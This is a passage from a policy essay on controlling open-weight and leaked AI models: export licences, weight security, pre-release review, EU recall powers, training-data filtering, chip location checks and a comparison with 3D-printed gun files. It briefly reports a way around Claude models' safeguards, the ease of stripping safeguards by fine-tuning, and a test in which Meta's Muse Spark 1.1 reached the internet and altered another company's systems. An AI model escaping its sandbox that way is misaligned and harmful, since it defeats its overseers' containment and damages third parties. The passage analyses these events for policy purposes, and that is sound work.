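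The chairmen made 12 recommendations, and none of those that Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe is a general ban. They recommended that the government keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and test them systematically. To make Chinese models easier to find, they proposed a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also wanted an American open-weight programme, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they asked for federal computing power for its developers.

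A ban on using a model in government contract work is much easier to enforce than a ban on possessing it, because the government can require contractors to declare their models and can cancel a contract if the declaration is false. But the contract ban applies only to those who seek government contracts, and it doesn't cover a private copy that a contractor's employee keeps at home.

### Retreat and chokepoints

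In the same week, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the story, which AsiaOne published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the idea was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support. It would apply to companies like Airbnb but not to private copies of the models, and it would depend on companies knowing which models are in the products they buy. A federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, so the government might have to make a disclosure too.

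By then American officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, which the White House had accused in July of using banned chips, could still publish its weights. Chinese models held the top three places by usage in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. President Trump had just met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoken warmly about China.

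Officials partly turned to chokepoints, but they mostly retreated. The liability order for hosts, which would have limited everyday use the most of the four plans, never took effect. The plans on federal procurement and public disclosure were still proposals. The government carried out only the September advisory, which advised American labs.

Most of this happened for reasons other than the difficulty of a ban. The officials who stopped the 2025 plans were worried about innovation, and those who held back the blacklist in June 2026 were worried about Beijing. Hawley's bill never left committee, and later plans targeted labs and companies from the start, so no one turned to hosts after trying and failing to remove private copies.

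Enforcement problems shaped some of the advice. The chairmen argued that because copies are hard to trace, the government should record where models come from and act before they spread further. Ball argued for restraint because evasion is easy, and too much pressure on the big hosts would only send customers to worse ones. His response is the opposite of what the legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls an "enforcement-need slope", in which evasion of a law creates demand for harsher measures.

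## Controls on developers before release

A developer that has not yet released its weights is much easier to regulate than the people who later download them. It is a single company with a known address, and if it has not shared the weights, one order can cover every copy. Governments have tried to regulate developers at this stage, but some of their rules are no longer in force and others are still drafts.

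| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Penalty | Models already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10^26 operations, by a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | Up to $1 million per violation | No duty to secure published weights |
| US export rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Closed weights from training with 10^26 operations or more | Get a licence before sending the weights abroad | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations | Excluded |
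| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (withdrawn) | A letter naming two models | Get a licence before any foreigner uses them | As above | Outside the export regulations |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Any of 23 listed AI technologies | Get a licence to export | Those of existing Chinese export law | Exempt |
| US federal review, August 2026 | Results on classified tests | None, but developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access | None | Open-weight models exempt |
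| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting at 10^25 operations | Assess risks, protect the weights, carry out measures the Commission requests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |

An operation here is one addition or multiplication during training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest LLaMA model had 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/180 of the American thresholds and 1/18 of the European one, so none of them would have applied to the model that leaked in 2023.

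Thresholds of this kind also go out of date. In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, points out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests.

### Keeping the weights from leaking

Most discussions of weight security start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop:

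1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who spend little effort on any one target.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely managed systems and to give far fewer people access to the weights. It thought no developer could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would require help from governments' security services.

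Laboratories have adopted some of these controls voluntarily. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, during which the developer might notice. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop a determined state.

The January 2025 export rule would have made the same idea a legal requirement. AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets security conditions for companies that store the most advanced closed weights abroad. They had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, vet their staff, pass an outside assessment every year and cap the data leaving through every interface. If the cap still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow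 API built for a purpose such as answering prompts.

Copying a 1.4-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, over six months requires about 89 kilobytes per second. One person reading a chatbot's replies needs less than a hundredth of that, but a service with thousands of users needs far more. A cap alone therefore can't protect a popular service, which is presumably why the rule also restricted the kind of interface the service could use. Companies had until January 2026 to comply, but the government abandoned the rule before then.

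SB 53 is much less specific and sets no minimum level of security. A large developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff, and California can fine it for not doing what it described. Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A leak like LLaMA's would therefore not have been reportable, even if the model had been large enough for the law to cover.

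European law requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models above its higher threshold. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, waives its cybersecurity commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because protecting a model's weights has little public benefit when people can download a better model.

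None of these measures deals directly with leaks like Meta's and Mistral's, which came from people the companies had trusted with the files. RAND's advice to limit access is the most relevant, because researchers who are given an API instead of the files have no copy to leak.

### Export licences for weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes how they worked. A developer needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one for most of the world. Companies based in listed allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they met certain conditions.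 The rule also covered weights that foreign data centres had produced with controlled American chips, as well as fine-tuned and quantised (compressed) versions of controlled models.

The rule did not cover published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a Chinese company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned sensibly that a licence achieves little when a foreign government can download a stronger model for free. But the exemption meant that one open release anywhere could remove much of the control.

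The rule would have been harder to apply to a leak. The export regulations treat software as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. A torrent of stolen weights meets the first condition, but the owner has given no one permission to share them. The rule's security conditions exempted only "intentional publication", which does not include leaks. On a strict reading, leaked weights would have stayed under export control, and everyone who sent them abroad would have needed a licence that BIS would rarely grant. Prosecutors could then have charged uploaders, but this would not have recovered the files.

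This was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it had told enforcement officers not to enforce the rule and would replace it. The formal repeal was still to come. BIS said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It gave no reason specific to weights, and in January it had said that probably no existing model was large enough to need a licence.

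### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

Thirteen months later the same department used export law against two closed models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

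The legal basis was doubtful. Since 2009, BIS had held that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the weights, so calling this a "release" of the technology is a stretch. Handing over the weights themselves probably would count as one. Existing export law therefore applies most clearly to a closed developer's files. It no longer applies once those files are published, because the regulations don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain.

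One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the dispute soon lost its urgency. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5. It then withdrew the controls altogether after Anthropic added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. At a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the order and said none had needed to.

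Whatever its legal merits, the order could work only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have had no clear legal force and Anthropic could not have shut off access to the models.

### China's draft

China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API. The American order in June did almost the reverse, treating access through an API as an export. The Chinese draft is easier to defend on this point because it controls where the model's files go.

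The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers, so DeepSeek's and Moonshot's existing models would be unaffected. Future models may be treated differently, because the draft offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some developers would need permission before publishing. The American rule did not require this, since a developer could avoid the rule by publishing. If Beijing keeps this provision and applies it strictly, it could reduce the supply of new Chinese open-weight models in America more than any American proposal to ban them. However, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

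### Testing models before release

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* (2024) weighs three options for how the government should treat open-weight models: restrict the most capable ones, monitor them while building the ability to act, or leave them alone and perhaps promote them. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about the added risk from open weights to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have taken away the open models that researchers were using to study those risks.

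NTIA's plan was for officials to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with a threshold set in advance, and act if the risk crossed it. NTIA recognised that they would have to act early, because once an open model has a dangerous ability "it may be impossible to wholly remove" that ability from circulation. It therefore wanted the government to test the best closed models as a warning of what open ones would soon do. It called the time lag between the two the "policymaking runway". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put that lag at six to twelve months. That is enough time to write a warning but leaves little time to pass a law, and Kimi K3 suggests that the lag can be shorter.

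The federal government began building a testing programme in 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. That May, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* described an early idea to let agencies see new models first but not block them. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. The NSA and CISA were to develop classified tests to decide which models qualify.

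The order makes the programme voluntary and rules out any mandatory licence, but Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the threat of another export order makes the programme voluntary in name only. The sequence of events supports this, at least for companies that sell access to closed models.

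Officials finished the details of the review in early August, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open-weight models would not go through it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American open-weight models. The government had not published the framework by September, so its exact scope isn't known. Officials had told companies that they might extend it to open weights later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

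The exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most, since developers can't correct or withdraw copies that people already hold. The best defence of the exemption is NTIA's argument that if closed models reach each dangerous ability first, officials can learn from testing them what to expect from open ones. But this early warning helps only if somebody can act on it, and the programme gives officials no way to delay an open release.

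*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet, which it should not have been able to reach, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be odd for the government to review the closed model but not the open one.

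Opponents reply that users can strip an open model's safeguards in minutes, so testing the official version is a poor guide to what criminals will run. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output. This answer is weak because the developer of a closed model sees those customers and can cut them off. A better answer is that testers can strip the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. If the stripped model still can't help anyone build a weapon, the ease of removing its safeguards matters much less.

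MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and would rely on hosting platforms and cloud companies to block access to them. If an American developer has not yet published its model, an order to the developer would be enough. Banning a Chinese model that is already on the internet would raise all the problems of the import bans that politicians have proposed since 2025.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make it difficult for the government to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The court requirement is attractive after June, when a single department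 withdrew two products by letter.

Requiring proof in court is more workable for closed models than for open ones. If a court takes a month to rule on a closed model, people may come to harm in that month, but the order can still restrict the model afterward. If the developer of an open model uploads the weights before the ruling, the government can win the case and gain almost nothing. An imminent risk is also hard to prove when nobody outside the company has used the model. A court could effectively block an open release only if the developer had to wait for the ruling.

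### What the EU could recall

The EU AI Act goes further than the American measures because it gives a regulator an explicit power over models already on the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a discussion with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a provider that doesn't carry out a requested measure.

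What it means to withdraw or recall a model is clear enough for a closed model, as Anthropic's response to the American order shows, but unclear for an open-weight one. The Act defines the two terms only for AI systems, the finished products that people build around a model. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from reaching the market. Recalling one means trying to get it back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. The definition of recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" this, so if the Commission applies it to models by analogy, a provider might comply by making a serious effort that fails.

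Such an effort could still include several useful steps:

- The provider could delete its own uploads and ask hosting platforms to remove other people's copies.
- It could tell companies that run the model for customers to stop, and end their licences if its terms allow that.
- It could warn known users and offer them a corrected version.

Businesses in Europe would probably cooperate with the recall, since they have their own legal duties and little wish to build products on a recalled model, but people with private copies could ignore it.

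Derivative models would also be a problem. The request goes to the provider, and the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuned versions take far less, so their makers would normally fall outside the Commission's power over general-purpose models. The original developer has no control over the files of these versions either. A recall that covered only the official version of a popular open model could leave hundreds of closely related versions available.

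The Commission could avoid much of this by acting before release, while the developer still has the only copies of the model. It can then ask for information, evaluate the model and press for changes. Developers also have a reason to be careful about publishing weights if they know that the Commission could request a recall and that no recall of open weights can fully succeed. The power to request a recall may therefore have more effect as a deterrent than when it is used.

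### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

All of these rules try to control who gets the weights. Developers can also try to make the weights less dangerous if they leak. Most safeguards don't do this, because developers add them after the main training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge, and attackers can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists this fine-tuning better if it never learns that knowledge.

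The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which was about 8% of all documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. In a less strict version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

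The team measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons. The original questions were flawed, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never showed the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

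The team then tested the attack that matters for open weights by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after the initial training. Those methods were also fragile in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid them, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

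The results are limited because the models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions tested knowledge of facts related to weapons, not the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could also answer well when the team put a relevant passage in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding one of the later safeguards helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Teaching models false biology worked no better than filtering alone.

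Filtering training data probably works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but other researchers' experiments suggest that it does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or trying to help with harmful requests. It may also work poorly against cyberattacks. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of what it needs to exploit them, and a developer can't remove programming from the training data and still sell a coding assistant.

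The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which might cost $100 to $150 to rent. Good training text is harder to get. The team's dataset came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. The difficulty of getting this text could stop a lone amateur, but a well-funded group could pay for it, and would only have to do so once. Anyone who puts the missing knowledge back can upload the altered weights for others to use.

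## Controls on chips, computing services and networks

Someone with a copy of a model still needs a machine to run it, and machines that can run the largest models are scarce and expensive. A government can count chips and stop them at a border, which it can't do with files. So even if nobody can recover a leaked copy, a government might be able to keep most people from using it.

### The cost of running a large model

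At four bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1,400 GB. A common type of data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory, so an operator needs at least 18 of them just to hold the weights. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, takes up 33 GB at the same precision and fits on one.

The real figures for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, are a little higher because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at more than four bits. AMD (2026), a chipmaker that published instructions for running K3, gives the file size as 1.56 TB, which would require 20 of the 80 GB chips. AMD used eight of its own chips, which have 288 gibibytes (about 309 GB) each. The loaded weights take up 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a conversation of a million tokens adds about 14 more.

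A company that wants to serve many customers needs more than the minimum hardware. Google Cloud has a guide to running K3 on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and Hyperstack, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. Tom's Hardware concludes that fairly few organisations could run K3 at scale.

This makes large operators a useful point of control. They have to buy or rent the chips, house them where there is enough power, and advertise for customers, so officials can easily find them. If K3 had leaked from a closed developer, an order to a few dozen cloud and hosting companies would have kept it from most people, even if the torrent had stayed available.

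But someone who wants a model for a single purpose doesn't need to run it at scale. K3 is a mixture of experts, and each token passes through only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. The experts take up 1,446 GB, all of which has to be in memory because the next token may need different experts, but each token uses only about 26 GB of it. Ordinary server memory, which is slower than a GPU's but much cheaper, may therefore be fast enough. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by a Hugging Face user, proposes running K3 this way on old business servers, with a GPU doing part of the work, to avoid paying over $100,000 for a GPU cluster. Such a machine would be much too slow for a public chatbot, but it might suit somebody who leaves a program searching for software flaws overnight.

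Renting is also cheap for short jobs. One early LLaMA user paid $1.50 an hour for an 80 GB chip, and at that price 20 chips cost $30 an hour. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A criminal group could afford such attacks without owning any chips.

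### How quickly smaller models catch up

K3 is unlikely ever to fit on a home computer. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, describes one of the more extreme compressions in regular use, which reduces DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Compressed to the same degree, K3 would still take up roughly 790 GB, enough to fill ten 80 GB chips. Hardware therefore limits the use of K3's weights for a long time, but other developers soon publish smaller models that can do the same things.

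In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers tune small models to particular tests more often than large ones, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The policy implication, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, is that whatever the best models can do is likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

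More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed closed models by four months on average since January. The gap seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's official AI testing institute put it at four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven in October. These figures include models like K3, so they measure how soon any open-weight model matches an ability of closed models. Models small enough to run on a gaming card take longer to match it.

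The laptop post gives some idea of the second step. Its author took the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout, and looked up the best open-weight model that would fit on it at five dates. On one composite index, the score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The larger gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, scored 33 and took up 63 GB. Eight months later a Chinese model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and took up 15 GB. (The scores come from uncompressed versions, and the author estimates that a four-bit copy typically loses one to three points.)

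Since the laptop's memory stayed the same, the gains came mostly from better models and better compression. A freeze on new hardware sales in 2024 would not have prevented them. Costs are falling on larger machines too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing this year would cost $100 to $200 next year.

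Control over large operators might therefore delay the spread of a given ability to home users by about a year. The delay would be much shorter for people who can rent 20 chips for an afternoon, unless the rental companies know what to look for.

### Chip controls and what they reach

Most of the existing and proposed controls on computing affect the training of new models more than the use of old ones.

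| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on training | Effect on a leaked copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | In force, with Congress close to tightening them | Large, in the restricted countries | Limits big services there; little effect on one user |
| Location checks on exported chips | In a bill due to join the annual defence bill | Makes it harder to build a cluster from smuggled chips | None if the chip is where it should be |
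| Identity checks by cloud companies | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024; President Trump later revoked one of the orders behind it | Can reveal who is training a large model | May help police find a customer afterwards |
| Chips that refuse unapproved models | An idea, with no American law requiring it | Could prevent unapproved training | Could stop private use, but only on new chips |

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before LLaMA leaked, so the failure to recall LLaMA can't have caused the policy. In December 2026 the government still allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case but banned sales of the newer Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act would put the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July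 that members of Congress were moving three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The Commerce Department was also tightening its own rules. On 16 November, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described a new rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

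Export limits affect training more than running a model because training takes far more chips. Meta used 2,048 GPUs to train its largest LLaMA model in 2023, and developers use far more for a model like K3. Someone who smuggles 20 chips into China can't train a rival to K3 with them but can run a copy of it. Export limits also don't stop someone in the United States from buying the same chips legally.

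#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills set to go into the defence package, is meant to expose smuggling by verifying where exported chips are. In the strictest method it allows, as TechSpot explains, a chip exchanges messages with a server over a secure channel. The server uses the delay and the speed of signals to estimate how far away the chip is.

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose the United States has licensed a chip for use in Singapore. If the chip replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. If a smuggler moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no reply can arrive in under 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay a reply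 to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also needs a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine, so that the server can verify which chip replied. Because real cables take detours, the method is accurate enough to tell countries apart but not buildings.

The chip industry has disputed whether this is practical. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review before any law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker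 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in tracking being feasible, but the method needs little more than a clock and a key.

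The law may not require this method. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among location signals, inspections and other mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the inspections only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could move smuggled chips out first. The objection is sound, although Rehman has no legal training. Inspectors of nuclear sites make unannounced visits for the same reason. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

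For leaked weights, the bill's limits matter more than the choice of method. The bill covers chips sent abroad but not those in American homes and offices. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that one draft excluded consumer hardware, which is what most people use to run small models. A location check also shows only where a chip is, not which model it is running, so a properly licensed chip in Singapore would pass even if it were running a stolen model.

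#### Identity checks by cloud companies

People who can't buy enough chips can rent them, so a cloud company's customer records are an obvious place to look for misuse. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting requirement. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce apply export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet.

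A reporting duty based on the amount of computing used would miss almost everyone who only runs a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so K3, with about 103 billion active parameters, needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A customer would have to generate nearly 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in several American rules, and $1,000 spent on attacks would buy far fewer.

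Identity checks without any threshold would be more useful. They could deter some criminals from renting under their own names and give police a lead after an attack. But a company that rents out plain machines would not know from these checks alone which model a customer had loaded, since such companies don't normally inspect customers' files. Services that run a chosen model for their customers know which model they are running, and the liability order that American officials considered in 2025 would have applied to those services.

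#### Chips that restrict what they run

Foster's original plan went further than location checks. Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to track chips and stop them from starting up without a valid export licence. That would disable smuggled chips, but a licensed chip would still run a leaked model like any other.

To stop a particular leaked model, the chip would have to check what it loads. It could compare a fingerprint of each file with a list of banned models, but changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint, so anyone could evade the list in seconds. Alternatively, the chip could run only approved models, each with a digital signature that it can verify. Games consoles use this method to block pirated games, with some success. Such a chip would not run a leaked copy even after somebody altered it. It would also block every model that a student, a hospital or a small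 company had made or fine-tuned, until an authority signed it. The chip would also have to recognise language models, which would be difficult because a GPU runs them as a series of multiplications much like those in a weather forecast.

Congress has shown little interest in requiring controls that disable or slow down chips. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act did not require kill switches, prohibited features that disable a chip without due process, and postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials had studied them. Even a strict law would apply only to new chips, and the gaming cards and laptops that people already own can run models that are better than LLaMA for as long as the hardware lasts.

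### Blocking download addresses

Governments can also try to block copies in transit. Since 2012, British courts have ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a site that lists torrents, and a court could do the same to a site that offers leaked weights. This stops people who give up when a link fails, but not those who use a virtual private network (an encrypted connection through another country), find a mirror site or already have the torrent link. A copy on Hugging Face is harder to block on its own because the connection is encrypted, so the provider can see which site a user visits but not which page. It would have to block the whole site, with more than 3 million models, to block one. Download size is also little help in identifying leaked weights. K3 takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, but a four-bit copy of the smallest LLaMA model is no larger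 than a film. Blocking also doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded or pass on by hand.

### 3D-printed guns

Lawmakers have faced a similar choice with 3D-printed guns, between controlling the files and controlling the machines that use them. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. By the group's count, people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. Defense Distributed complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay.

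The group sued in 2015, and the courts declined to suspend the order while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the files days after they had gone back up. Wilson responded by selling them on drives sent by mail. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which normally don't cover anything already published. Commerce made an exception for files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the firearm. An appeals court let the change go ahead in 2021. Commerce made no such exception for published model weights in its 2025 rule. The lawsuits all concerned whether the group could post the files again, and they did not lead to the recovery of any copies.

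#### The printer laws of 2026

In 2026 legislators in several states proposed rules for 3D printers themselves, and New York was the first to pass one. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 May as part of the state budget. The law sets up a ban on selling 3D printers that lack technology to block the printing of gun frames and receivers, although that technology did not yet exist. Buyers with both state and federal firearms-industry licences are exempt.

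California followed in September with a law that exempts existing 3D printers, according to Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Morales and Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, both report that the duty to include blocking technology begins only after ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, publishes one for it. Both states had therefore passed laws without showing that a printer could carry them out.

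Making GPUs recognise leaked models may be very hard. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that no program can reliably detect gun parts, because many have the same shapes as harmless ones, and a model of a hand drill looks somewhat like a pistol. A strict program would stop people from printing drills, while a lenient one would let designers disguise a gun. A GPU that had to recognise a leaked model would face the same difficulty. Older printers and GPUs are also a problem, because they lack such checks. A printer rule has one advantage, which is that it needs to detect only a few kinds of part.

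#### Whether the failed removal led to the printer laws

The timing doesn't fit Volokh's enforcement-need slope well, although the sequence looks like it, with the government failing to remove the files and then regulating the printers. Thirteen years passed between the removal order and the New York law, and lawmakers tried other measures first. In December 2013 Congress renewed its ban on guns that metal detectors can't find, which regulates the weapon itself. About a third of the states later banned or regulated homemade guns without serial numbers. New York also still targeted files. The law that covers printers bans distributing gun designs, and bans possessing them with the intent to make a gun without a licence.

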